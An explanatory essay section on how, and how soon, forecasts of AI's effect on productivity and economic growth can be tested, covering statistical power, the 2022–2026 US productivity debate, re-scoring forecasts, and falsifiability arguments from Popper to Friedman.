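### How many years an effect needs

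One outcome can still be informative if the forecast effect is large compared with the ordinary variation in growth. Suppose productivity growth varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and that the years are independent. The standard error of an average over n years is 1.5 divided by the square root of n, which gives 0.47 points for ten years. An effect reaches two standard errors when

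n = (2 × 1.5 / effect)²

An effect of 1.5 points a year, roughly the size in the 2023 Goldman report, therefore takes 4 years to reach two standard errors. But if the true effect is exactly two standard errors, chance will push the measured average below that threshold about half the time. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect (80 percent statistical power), the effect has to be about 2.84 standard errors, which doubles the wait.

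| Extra growth (points a year) | Years to reach two standard errors | Years for 80 percent power |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 36 | 73 |
| 0.07 | More than 1,800 | About 3,700 |

Acemoglu's estimate for TFP is the smallest effect. Even its labor productivity equivalent, about 0.1 points, would take 900 years to reach two standard errors.

Effects on GDP take longer to detect, because GDP varies more. *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions* (Müller and Watson, 2016) reports a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points for annual growth in US GDP per person from 1947 to 2014. With that much variation, a 1.5-point effect on annual growth takes about ten years to reach two standard errors, and a 0.5-point effect takes 92 years.

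### Uncertainty about the trend

These calculations assume the judge knows what average growth would have been without the new technology. If the judge estimates it from the previous ten years, that estimate also has a standard error of 0.47, and the difference between the two decades has a standard error of 0.67. After ten years, an effect of 1.5 points would then be 2.2 standard errors from zero instead of 3.2.

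Using a longer history doesn't solve this problem, because the underlying trend can change. The US productivity slowdown after 2004 was about as large as the boost that the Goldman economists expect from AI, so anyone who used the previous decade as the baseline for those years would have been wrong by about that much.

Müller and Watson developed a method for making long-run predictions when the trend may be moving. They discard the quick ups and downs in a series and keep its average and a small number of slow waves, twelve in most of their work. These waves show how much the average has tended to drift. Because the waves are so few, the data can't establish exactly how persistent the drift is, and the method allows for many possibilities, from a fixed average to one that wanders without limit.

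Using data through 2014, Müller and Watson calculated a 90 percent range of 0.0 to 3.2 percent for average US labor productivity growth over the next ten years. If annual growth rates were independent, with a known average of 1.6 percent and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the range would be only 0.8 to 2.4 percent. Their range is twice as wide, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.95 points.

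Waiting longer hardly helps if Müller and Watson are right. If years were independent and the average were known, the range for 75 years would be little more than a third as wide as the range for ten. Their main method still gives 0.0 to 3.2 percent for 75 years, because the trend has more time to drift. The 1,800 years in the power calculation may therefore be too optimistic, since data from distant centuries would be of little help in estimating the trend in this one.

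Their range may be too wide for this purpose. Lunsford and West found a typical correlation of only 0.1 between productivity growth in one year and the next. Across all the series they considered likely to have a stable average, 68 percent ranges calculated by assuming that years are independent contained the ten-year outcome only about half the time. But for productivity growth and other series with little year-to-year correlation, assuming independence worked about as well as the better models. This supports the smaller standard error, although large annual swings make a slow drift hard to detect.

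The width of a forecast range also depends on the period used to measure past variation. Müller and Watson considered what an economist in 1946 would have predicted for growth in GDP per person over the next 46 years. Data from 1901 to 1946, which include the Depression and two world wars, give a 67 percent range of 0.1 to 3.7 percent a year. The smaller variation of the postwar years would have given a range of 1.3 to 2.4 percent. Actual growth was 2.1 percent, inside both ranges, so this outcome does not show which range had the right width.

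### Which AI forecasts the data could separate

The standard error for judging AI forecasts on a ten-year average is 0.47 points in the optimistic case and 0.95 points in the pessimistic case. The next table applies both to four pairs of estimates, all expressed as labor productivity growth. It assumes that each effect operates throughout a decade ending in the mid-2030s, which favors Goldman's undated estimate.

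| Pair | Gap (points a year) | Gap in standard errors, independent years | Gap in standard errors, drifting trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman's 2023 report and Acemoglu | 1.4 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Aghion and Bunel's median and Acemoglu | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Top and bottom of Filippucci and colleagues' range | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Arnon and Acemoglu | Under 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Only the gap between the Goldman and Acemoglu estimates exceeds two standard errors, and only in the optimistic case, where years are independent. In that case, if productivity growth came out exactly as the Goldman estimate implies, the outcome would be nearly 80 times as likely under Goldman's estimate as under Acemoglu's, which would persuade most people. With a drifting trend, the same outcome would be only three times as likely, and someone who strongly favored Acemoglu's estimate beforehand could reasonably still favor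 it.

For the two pairs with a gap of 0.9 points, the same calculation gives a ratio of about 6 in the optimistic case and 1.6 in the pessimistic one. Aggregate data could favor one forecast over the other but probably not settle which is right. Arnon's and Acemoglu's forecasts are too close together for total productivity to be useful in choosing between them. Aggregate data also can't usefully test Goldman's forecast that AI will add 0.4 points to GDP growth in 2034, because ordinary variation in a single year's growth is several times larger.

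Forecasts of explosive growth are much easier to separate from conventional ones. Growth of 15 percent in GDP per person would be more than five standard deviations above a normal postwar year. Müller and Watson's 90 percent range for average growth over ten years ended at 6.2 percent, even when they used data going back to 1901. One or two years of explosive growth would therefore distinguish the "extreme" path of Korinek and colleagues from their "modest" one, and Moll and Imas's bet should have a clear winner by the time the 2033 figures are out.

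If explosive growth did not occur before 2036, that would count heavily against anyone who had confidently predicted it for the early 2030s, but only slightly against a forecast that runs to 2100. Suppose someone in 2023 gave explosive growth a 50 percent chance by the end of the century and spread that chance evenly over the years. Less than 8 percentage points of it would fall before 2036. If explosive growth had not occurred by then, the chance of it by 2100 would drop only to about 46 percent.

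## Separating the technology's effect from everything else

Even if US productivity grows fast enough over the next ten years to favor the Goldman estimate over Acemoglu's, that would not show that AI caused the faster growth. To say that AI added one percentage point a year to growth is to compare the actual economy with a counterfactual, the same economy over the same years without AI. Nobody can observe the counterfactual economy, so no agency publishes the difference.

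The published figure for labor productivity can change for many reasons besides AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) lists influences that include technology, investment, how fully firms use their capacity, how they organize production, the skill of managers and the effort of workers. A change in any of these could be mistaken for an effect of AI.

### Estimating growth without the technology

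In growth accounting, AI's measured contribution comes from the equipment and software that firms buy to use it. Suppose AI equipment and software earn 2 percent of national income and the stock of them grows by 30 percent a year. They contribute 2 percent of 30, or 0.6 percentage points, to annual output growth. Any further gain, for example from firms learning to organize work around AI, is counted in total factor productivity (TFP), along with every other source of growth that isn't an input.

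The 0.6-point figure overstates the difference this equipment made. Without AI, firms would have spent some of the money on other equipment, which would also have raised output. The method also bases its estimate of equipment's contribution on what the equipment cost, so a data center that turns out to be useless can still count as a contribution for years.

Some commentators add up AI spending within GDP, which measures something different. If a company spends $100 million on a data center, including $60 million on imported chips, GDP rises by only $40 million because GDP excludes goods made abroad. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), an accounting study separate from the Federal Reserve paper of almost the same name, found that AI-related investment has given exceptional support to demand. But it says that isolating AI's contribution to costs, revenues and profits is extremely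 challenging.

Researchers can instead compare industries or firms that use AI heavily with others that barely use it. If productivity growth rises by 1.5 percentage points among the heavy users and by 0.5 points among the others, the 1-point gap estimates AI's effect. A recession that hit all industries equally would not change this gap. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG) converts an industry's gain into a national one by multiplying the industry's productivity growth by its share of all hours worked. An industry with 5 percent of hours and 2 percent growth contributes 0.1 points to national productivity growth.

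Any effect of AI that reaches all industries equally also cancels out. If software firms use AI to make cheaper tools for everyone, part of the 0.5-point rise elsewhere is due to AI, and the comparison leaves it out. The comparison can also overstate AI's effect, because well-run firms may adopt AI earlier and would have improved faster anyway, or because heavy users may gain by hiring the best workers away from other firms.

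A third method projects growth without AI from earlier data and subtracts the projection from what happened. Checking Arnon's forecast for 2035 requires a projection of this kind. The answer depends heavily on which earlier years the judge uses. US labor productivity grew by 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and four averages in common use give these results:

| Years used for the baseline | Average growth (percent a year) | Growth above the baseline (points) |
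|---|---|---|
| 2013–2019 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| The decade before 2025 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Since 1947 | 2.1 | 0 |

Average growth since 1947 includes earlier technology booms, so it may be too high a baseline. Growth in the 2010s was unusually slow, so an average from those years may be too low. Even a perfect baseline would only show how much faster the economy grew than expected, and that difference would include the effects of AI and every other unexpected influence on growth.

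### The rise in US productivity since 2022

Economists are arguing over whether AI has sped up US productivity growth. Labor productivity grew by about 1.3 percent a year from 2013 to 2019 and by about 2.4 percent a year after 2022. The timing suggests AI as a cause, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, but the labor market was also recovering from the pandemic.

Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the productivity J-curve, argued in the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that AI's payoff had become visible. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) describes his evidence. BLS had just cut its estimate of US jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while a running estimate put fourth-quarter GDP growth at 3.7 percent. More output from fewer workers than previously thought means higher productivity, and Brynjolfsson calculated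 that productivity had grown by about 2.7 percent in 2025. He concluded that the US was moving from the investment phase of the J-curve to a "harvest phase", but cautioned that confirming a trend would take several more periods of sustained growth.

Philip Luck, who directs the economics program at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gave a different explanation in July 2026. In CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, he argues that firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021, which economists call labor hoarding, because they expected demand to recover sooner than it did. Since 2022, he says, firms have let that surplus shrink, so output per hour has risen without any new technology. If Luck is right, the faster growth will end when the surplus is gone.

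The disagreement matters for federal budget forecasts. In February 2026, CBO added an AI-related productivity adjustment to its baseline forecast for the first time. Luck estimates that federal borrowing over ten years would be about $2.2 trillion higher than expected if the labor-driven part of the acceleration reversed completely.

#### Was 2025 the start of a payoff?

Later data have weakened Brynjolfsson's case. These are the figures for nonfarm businesses, which produce about three quarters of US GDP, from the tables that the Bureau of Labor Statistics published in September 2026:

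| Period | Output (percent a year) | Hours worked | Labor productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.9 | −0.1 | 3.0 |
| 2025 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| Late 2019 to mid-2026 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 2.1 |

Productivity growth in 2025 was 2.1 percent, not 2.7. Some of the gap may come from the choice of dates, since growth from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025 was 2.5 percent. But both figures are below the 3.0 percent of 2024, which counts against the claim that the payoff began in 2025. The fourth quarter also turned out weaker than it had looked. In the same tables, nonfarm business output grew at an annual rate of 1.3 percent that quarter, although this measure is narrower than GDP.

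The jobs revision removed 403,000 jobs, about a quarter of one percent of US payrolls, so by itself it can raise measured productivity by only about a quarter of a percent. In March 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) did revise productivity up, because it lowered hours worked in every quarter from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025 and left output unchanged. This revision and growth in the fourth quarter together raised average productivity growth since late 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year.

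Even a figure of 2.7 percent would not have shown that AI was the cause. The Decoder, a technology news site, objected that the data are noisy and that spending on AI infrastructure might explain the GDP growth. Ma also reports more specific evidence from Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics. Output in information and communication technology rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment there fell, and Brown concluded that AI was making a large contribution. This evidence at least concerns an industry that uses a lot of AI. But the same industry sells equipment and services for the AI build-out, so it would have been busy even if its own staff had gained nothing from using AI.

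#### Was it surplus labor?

Luck starts with growth accounting. Labor input grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly through 2025 than in 2013–2019, while output growth barely changed. Luck says the labor slowdown is large enough to account for the whole rise in TFP growth.

This arithmetic is consistent with both his explanation and Brynjolfsson's. If labor input grows 1.3 points more slowly and output growth stays the same, measured TFP growth rises by two thirds of 1.3, or nearly 0.9 points, whatever slowed the labor input. Firms might have dropped workers who had little to do, or AI might have let them produce the same output with fewer people. Luck accepts that the pattern alone could fit labor-saving technology, but replies that growth in capital input also slowed, which would be odd during a wave of investment in such technology unless the statistics miss a great deal of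 intangible capital. Brynjolfsson's J-curve hypothesis is that the statistics do miss this capital.

Luck's next piece of evidence is a version of TFP from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that adjusts for utilization, meaning how intensively firms use the workers and machines they have. As The Overshoot, an economics newsletter, explains, people can push themselves to work harder in ways that the data do not immediately reveal, and this raises output without making anyone more efficient. The bank removes an estimate of that effect. Its adjusted measure grew by only 0.07 percent over the four quarters to early 2026, while labor productivity grew by about 2.5 percent. (The resemblance to Acemoglu's 0.07 points is a coincidence, because his figure is AI's contribution alone.)

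This is good evidence against a large, general improvement in efficiency during that year, but weaker evidence for labor hoarding. The missing 2.4 points could come from higher utilization, but also from more capital per hour or a more skilled workforce. Capital per hour can grow faster even when capital growth slows, if growth in hours slows more. If some of that capital is AI equipment, part of AI's contribution is not counted in TFP. The estimate also covers only one year. If adjusted TFP growth varies as much from year to year as the 1.5 points assumed earlier for labor productivity, a reading near zero is compatible with an underlying rate as high as 3 percent.

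The comparison of industries is the strongest part of Luck's case. He used six measures of each industry's exposure to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude. None of them predicted which industries cut back on labor after 2022, or where productivity accelerated through 2024. A measure of how much surplus labor an industry had kept did predict the cutbacks, even when Luck included it in the same regression as each AI measure.

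That makes it hard to credit AI with the acceleration of 2023 and 2024. But Luck's industry data end in 2024, before the year on which Brynjolfsson based his claim, and hardly any of the forecasts described earlier predicted a visible effect by 2024. BLS has since published 2025 results in *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries*, so researchers can repeat the comparison with that year included.

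Errors in measuring exposure also make a real effect harder to find. Baily and colleagues cite a warning that exposure measures are very sensitive to their assumptions. They also report that the Census Bureau put the share of US firms using AI at about 17 percent, while the consultancy McKinsey put it at 88 percent. McKinsey's figure is probably higher because it surveyed mostly large companies. If an index ranks industries partly at random, the relationship between exposure and productivity will look weaker than it is. Measurement error could instead exaggerate the hoarding result. If statisticians overestimated an industry's hours in 2021 and got them right later, the industry would seem to have hoarded workers and then shed them.

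AI can also save time without raising measured output. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) found that workers mostly spend the time they save on leisure at work or on other tasks. If an employee finishes a report an hour early and spends the hour reading the news, neither paid hours nor output changes. About 750 executives surveyed by the Atlanta Fed perceived larger productivity gains than researchers could find in measures such as revenue (Bove, 2026, *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn’t more efficient*). The Atlanta Fed attributed the difference to delays before the gains reach output, but the executives could also be overestimating the gains.

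A simple check suggests that hoarding can't explain the whole rise. Hoarding lowers productivity while firms build up surplus workers and raises it again when they let them go, so the two effects should cancel over the full period. If hoarding were the only cause, productivity growth from late 2019, before the hoarding, to the third quarter of 2026 should be close to its 2007 to 2019 average of 1.5 percent a year. It averaged 2.2 percent, which left productivity nearly 5 percent higher after almost seven years than it would have been at the old rate. For Luck to explain this by hoarding alone, firms would have to have been overstaffed already in 2019 or be understaffed now.

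He also argues that today resembles the recovery after the 2009 recession more than the computer boom. Output grew by about 5 percent a year from 1995 to 2000, above its norm of 3 percent, whereas today, he writes, output is not accelerating and hours worked are falling. He is right about output, but hours worked in nonfarm businesses were slightly higher in mid-2026 than at the start of 2024. And output might not accelerate even in a real technology boom if there are few new workers to hire. If technology adds 1 percentage point to productivity growth and slow labor force growth takes 1 point off growth in hours, output grows no faster than before.

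The labor force seems to be growing slowly. In Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026), Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics says this is one reason total hours have slowed. Slow labor force growth is a third explanation for part of the rise in productivity, since it leaves more equipment per worker than there would otherwise be. Nicole Cervi of Wells Fargo adds that few people are changing jobs, which may be holding productivity back because workers aren't moving to jobs that suit them better.

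#### The newest data

BLS released its first estimate of productivity growth for the third quarter of 2026 on November 5. According to Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, with output up 3.7 percent and hours worked up 0.1 percent. BLS also raised its second-quarter figure from 1.4 to 2.1 percent because output had been stronger than it first estimated. Over the whole year, productivity grew by 2.1 percent, the same as in 2025.

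Both sides can cite this release. The quarter's growth came from output, as Brynjolfsson would expect, but hours hardly grew, as Luck would expect. The release makes a purely temporary explanation a little less likely, because four years is a long time to run down a surplus of workers. But growth of 2.1 percent is also the average since 1947, so there is little need for a revolutionary technology to explain it.

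Abdelrahman and Foerster (2026), in *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?*, looked for a lasting change using a statistical model in which the economy switches between periods of high and low growth. They found no strong evidence yet that a high-growth period had begun, because labor productivity had grown well but total factor productivity (TFP) had grown only modestly. The signals were similarly mixed early in the 1990s boom, which economists recognized only when it was well under way.

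Most plausibly, productivity growth has risen above its 2010s pace, the end of labor hoarding explains some of the rise, and AI explains little of it through 2024. AI's share since then is unknown. More years of data will help distinguish the two explanations. If Luck is right, productivity growth should fall back toward 1.3 percent once hiring returns to normal. If Brynjolfsson is right, it should stay high when hiring recovers, and the gains should become largest in the industries that use AI most. Brynjolfsson's bet with the economist Robert Gordon is only about how fast productivity grows, so settling it doesn't require knowing the cause.

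### Re-scoring a forecast with the inputs that occurred

A forecast can also miss because something it took as given turned out differently. Climate scientists have a method for handling this problem. A climate projection combines a physical model with an assumption about future greenhouse gas emissions, and the model may be right even if the assumption is wrong.

In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues (2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with the temperatures that followed. Ten of the 17 were consistent with observations. When the researchers adjusted for the difference between the assumed and actual changes in greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate, 14 were consistent.

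They calculated how much warming each model produced for a given amount of forcing, so they didn't need to rerun the old models. Forcing is the change in the balance between the energy the Earth receives and the energy it loses, measured in watts per square meter. Suppose a model projected 0.9°C of warming from 1.8 watts of added forcing, and actual warming was 0.6°C. The projection was 50 percent too high. But if actual forcing rose by 1.2 watts, both the model and the real climate warmed by 0.5°C per watt, and the error came from the forcing fed into the model rather than from how the model responded to it.

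The best-known real case is similar. In 1988, the NASA scientist James Hansen and colleagues published a middle scenario that projected about 50 percent more warming over the next three decades than occurred. Most of the error arose because forcing, the change in Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other factors, grew more slowly than the scenario assumed. The model's warming per unit of forcing was consistent with observations.

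An economist could re-score Acemoglu's forecast the same way. In his working paper, he multiplied the share of tasks exposed to AI (19.9 percent), the share of those tasks that firms would find profitable to automate within ten years (23 percent), the average saving in labor costs (27 percent), and labor's share of costs (57 percent). The result is about 0.7 percent.

Suppose that by 2034 firms have automated 60 percent of the exposed tasks and save 40 percent on each, while the other two inputs are as he expected. His formula then gives a TFP gain of 2.7 percent. If a separate estimate of AI's effect on TFP is also 2.7 percent, the original forecast was wrong because of its inputs rather than its formula. If the separate estimate is 0.7 percent, the original forecast was accurate only because the errors in its inputs and formula offset each other.

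*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) shows how easily such an exercise can change more than it seems to. It puts a new productivity gain of 175.1 percent, projected from experiments with successive AI models, into Acemoglu's framework and arrives at about 20 percent over ten years. But it multiplies only three numbers and leaves out the share of exposed tasks that firms would find profitable to automate, which is 23 percent. Including that share would reduce the result to 4.6 percent. The formula is also an approximation for small changes, and a 175 percent gain is large. Because the new gain is itself a projection, the result is a competing forecast and doesn't re-score the old one.

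Re-scoring is harder in economics than in climate science. Thermometers record the warming, but the effect of AI on TFP has to be estimated by one of the three methods above, all of which have weaknesses. The inputs are also harder to separate from the theory. Emissions depend mostly on human decisions that are outside the climate model, whereas AI adoption depends on how much firms gain from it, which is part of what an economic model should predict. If a theory predicts slow adoption because it underestimates those gains, replacing its adoption figure with the actual one hides the mistake.

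Forecasters therefore have to state in advance which parts of a forecast are assumptions and which are findings. If adoption turns out differently, a forecaster can fairly ask for a re-score if they listed adoption as an assumption, but not if they presented slow adoption as a finding. Publishing the formula or the code also helps, because a judge can then change the inputs without guessing how the rest of the model would change.

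### Conditions that never occur

Re-scoring works when an input differs moderately from what the forecaster assumed, but it is less useful when the forecast concerns a situation that never arises. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, economists gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 14 percent chance. If they are right, there is an 86 percent chance that their forecast of growth under rapid progress will never be scored.

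A forecaster therefore risks little by attaching a bold prediction to an unlikely condition. Someone who publishes seven such forecasts, each with a condition that has a 14 percent chance of being met, can expect only about one to be tested. The forecaster's record will also be unrepresentative, since it includes only forecasts whose conditions were met. An economist could be excellent at predicting the effects of slow AI progress and have no idea what rapid progress would do.

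Judges can still learn something from an unscored forecast. If the same model also predicted growth under slow progress, they can test that prediction. They can also test individual links in the model, such as how quickly firms adopt a new AI system once it becomes cheaper than the staff time it saves. Neither test covers the extreme case, which might bring bottlenecks or feedback effects that are absent in ordinary times. The economists' 14 percent is also a forecast, and it can be scored whichever way AI develops.

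The experts forecast 4 percent growth if AI progress is rapid and 2.5 percent unconditionally, but the gap between these forecasts doesn't isolate the effect of rapid progress. Worlds with rapid progress probably also have more investment and fewer wars or financial crises, and some of the extra growth would come from those differences. The 2.5 percent forecast already includes some chance of rapid progress. If rapid progress occurs and growth reaches 4 percent, that would support the conditional forecast without showing how much of the growth came from AI.

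### Forecasts that change the outcome

Economic forecasts, unlike weather forecasts, can change what they predict, because people respond to them. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) describes a sound bank that fails because of a rumor. Depositors hear that the bank is insolvent and rush to withdraw their money. The bank then collapses, because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once. Someone who had predicted the failure would appear to have been right, although the bank was healthy when they made the prediction.

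Forecasts of an AI boom could partly fulfill themselves in a similar way. Bove writes that business investment in AI is surging because companies expect a productivity boom. Suppose optimistic forecasts persuade US firms to spend an extra 1 percent of GDP on data centers built entirely from domestic parts, with workers and machines that would otherwise have been idle. GDP rises by about 1 percent that year, even if the data centers never make anyone more productive. Spending would have to rise again to add another point to growth the next year, so the forecast can't fulfill itself in this way for long. Someone judging the forecast can look for productivity gains among the firms that use AI, which an investment boom alone would not produce.

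A warning can also prevent the outcome it predicts. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer. Further research supported the warning, and in 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production. The severe ozone loss that scientists had projected if CFC use kept growing did not happen, largely because governments acted on the warning. CFCs are also greenhouse gases, and their slower growth is part of why Hansen's middle scenario assumed too much forcing.

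It might seem that nobody can publish an accurate forecast if people will react to it. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, proved that this is wrong under fairly general conditions. Suppose an official forecaster expects AI to raise unemployment to 10 percent if the government does nothing. The government reads the forecast, and for every point by which it exceeds 4 percent, spends enough on retraining and hiring subsidies to cut unemployment by half a point:

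unemployment = 10 − 0.5 × (published forecast − 4)

If the forecaster predicts 10 percent unemployment, the government cuts the rate by 3 points, from 10 percent to 7. If the forecaster predicts 8 percent, the government cuts the rate by only 2 points, from 10 percent to 8, and the forecast comes true because it already allows for the government's reaction. Grunberg and Modigliani showed that at least one forecast that comes true in this way exists whenever the outcome stays within fixed limits and changes without jumps as the forecast changes.

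If the government's response doesn't change smoothly with the forecast, there may be no forecast that would prove accurate once published. Suppose unemployment will be 10 percent unless the government starts a program that cuts it to 5 percent, and the government will start the program only if the forecast is at least 8 percent. A forecast of 8 percent or more then leads to 5 percent unemployment, and any lower forecast leads to 10 percent, so every possible forecast is wrong. Even when an accurate forecast exists, finding it requires knowing how the government will react, which may be harder to predict than unemployment.

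A forecaster can allow for policy responses by publishing a conditional forecast, such as 10 percent unemployment if policy does not change. If the government then introduces a retraining program and unemployment is 7 percent, checking the forecast requires an estimate of how much the program lowered unemployment. If studies suggest 3 points, the forecast looks accurate, but if they suggest half a point, it looks too high.

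Without such an estimate, anyone whose alarm proves false can claim that the warning worked. The claim is credible for CFCs because governments did restrict them, production fell, and scientists could test the chemistry separately. Someone defending a failed forecast of mass unemployment would similarly have to name the policy, show that it took effect before the predicted job losses, and show that it was large enough to prevent them. If only some states adopted the policy, the others should have lost the jobs.

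## Whether long-run growth forecasts can be falsified

When a long-run forecast fails, its author can nearly always name something that got in the way. Skeptics can use this to argue that outcomes never really test such forecasts. The argument has four premises:

1. A forecast without a date can never fail.
2. A forecast that gives a probability other than 0 or 100 percent is compatible with any outcome.
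3. A model yields predictions only with the help of other assumptions, so its defenders can blame a miss on those.
4. A model that works in ordinary times may not work in unprecedented ones, so its past success is no guide to a technological upheaval.

### Missing dates and hedged probabilities

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that a theory is scientific only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. The encyclopedia entry *Popper, Karl Raimund (1902–1994)* explains that this criterion makes any claim that something exists "somewhere at some time" unempirical. The forecast that there will be explosive growth at some time is therefore not falsifiable, because no number of ordinary years would contradict it. The opposite forecast, that growth will never exceed 30 percent a year, is falsifiable, because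 one year of faster growth would refute it.

Long-run growth forecasts are unfalsifiable only if they are undated. Erdil and Besiroglu's forecast runs to 2100, so it can be checked, though not for decades. Hatzius and colleagues could have made the phrase "following widespread adoption" testable by defining it, for instance as the year in which half of US firms report using AI in a named survey.

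Popper saw that probabilities also make falsification difficult, because an event given a 90 percent chance can still fail to happen. He proposed, as a rule of method, that we treat an outcome as a refutation if the theory makes it extremely improbable. Suppose a forecaster gives each of twenty independent events a 90 percent chance, and only ten of them happen. If the probabilities were right, the chance of ten or fewer happening would be less than one in 100,000. The result doesn't strictly contradict the forecasts, but it is a good reason to stop trusting them.

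The rule doesn't help with a single forecast of even odds. If a forecast gives explosive growth a 50 percent chance of happening by 2100, neither outcome is improbable, so the skeptic is right that neither can refute it. The outcome can still favor a rival forecast, but not by much. If explosive growth doesn't happen by 2100, a forecaster who gave it a 5 percent chance will have given the actual outcome a probability of 95 percent, only 1.9 times the even-odds forecaster's 50 percent.

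### Blaming the other assumptions

The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment in physics never tests a hypothesis on its own, only together with the other assumptions used to predict the result. The philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point to all knowledge in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), arguing that people can keep any statement if they are willing to change enough others. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine thesis.

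Suppose an economist predicts that AI will raise US productivity growth to 3 percent a year by 2035, and growth turns out to be 1.5 percent. She based her prediction on a theory about AI and on auxiliary assumptions, such as that firms would adopt AI quickly and that there would be no long recession. She needed these assumptions to make a prediction, but they were not the claim being tested. The miss shows that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false, but it does not show which.

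Astronomers had the same problem in the nineteenth century, when Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and dropped the assumption that all the planets were known. He calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within about one degree of that position. Le Verrier later proposed another unknown planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but astronomers searched for it for decades without success. This time Newton's theory was wrong, and Einstein's general relativity explained the orbit in 1915.

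Le Verrier could reasonably blame an auxiliary assumption both times, because other astronomers could check the replacement he proposed. Economists can often do the same, because surveys measure how many firms use AI and everyone will know whether there was a recession. If firms adopted AI as expected, there was no recession, and growth was still only 1.5 percent, then the economist's theory is the part most likely to be wrong.

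### When "later" is an excuse

The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to tell a fair adjustment from an excuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes his approach as a radical revision of Popper's criterion. Lakatos judged whole research programs, which have a hard core of claims that supporters refuse to give up and a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. A program is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions and some of those come true, and degenerating if they only explain away failures. In *Science as Successful Prediction*, he accepts a new theory only if it "leads to the discovery of novel facts".

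The claim that the gains will come later can belong to either kind of program. Suppose the economist explains in 2036 that firms needed more time to reorganize. That alone predicts nothing, because it fits slow growth in every future year. But she could add that productivity in an industry speeds up about five years after half of its firms adopt AI. Productivity should then speed up around 2037 in industries that reached that point in 2032, and around 2041 in those that reached it in 2036. Someone who thinks AI has little effect would not expect that order, so the two views can be tested within a few years. If productivity doesn't speed up in the early industries and she changes five years to ten, her program is starting to degenerate.

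Economists can also check the delay predicted by the J-curve, in which uncounted investment in know-how first hides productivity growth and later exaggerates it. If the delay is real, surveys should show firms spending heavily on training and reorganization before the gains appear. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones of Stanford gives another reason for delay. He argues that growth can't accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of "weak links", the tasks that limit everything else. A large acceleration while people still did many essential tasks would be evidence against his argument.

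Lakatos distinguished progressive research programs from degenerating ones, but he set no deadline for abandoning a degenerating program because he thought it might recover. A forecaster who says the predicted growth is only delayed therefore has to set a date after which the forecast counts as wrong.

### Ordinary and unprecedented times

The economist Robert Lucas argued in "Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique" (1976) that a relationship in past data can break down when policy changes, because people change their behavior in response. In the 1960s, US unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, and some economists thought governments could lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. But workers and firms came to expect the inflation and allowed for it when setting wages and prices, and in the 1970s inflation and unemployment rose together.

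Lucas was writing about policy, but his critique also applies to a technology that changes how people work and invest. A model that correctly predicted growth of about 2 percent for decades may be useless in an economy where machines do most of the research.

Popper made an even broader objection in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that history depends on the growth of knowledge, and that nobody can know today what people will only discover tomorrow. This is a good reason not to predict particular inventions, but growth forecasts don't have to. Someone in 1947 who predicted that US labor productivity would grow by about 2 percent a year would have been right, even though nobody then could have described a smartphone.

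Economists usually respond to Lucas by building models on things that should stay the same when conditions change, such as people's preferences or the technical limits on production. They can also test a model on past upheavals. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's remark that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s. The post raises the question of whether anyone who had known this in 1970 would have predicted that US growth would stay at 2 percent. Many would have expected most workers to become obsolete. If a model makes the same mistake when given data up to 1970, its forecasts about AI deserve less trust.

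Such tests only partly answer the skeptic. AI may do most research by itself, which computers never did, so the history of computers can't show what would happen in that case.

### Judging a model by its predictions or its assumptions

Milton Friedman argued in "The Methodology of Positive Economics" (1953) that economists should judge a theory by how well it predicts what it is meant to explain, not by how realistic its assumptions are. In one of his examples, a theory assumes that each leaf on a tree deliberately seeks the most sunlight. Leaves don't deliberate, but the theory may still predict where they are densest. By Friedman's standard, treating all workers as identical is a flaw in a growth model only if a more realistic model predicts better.

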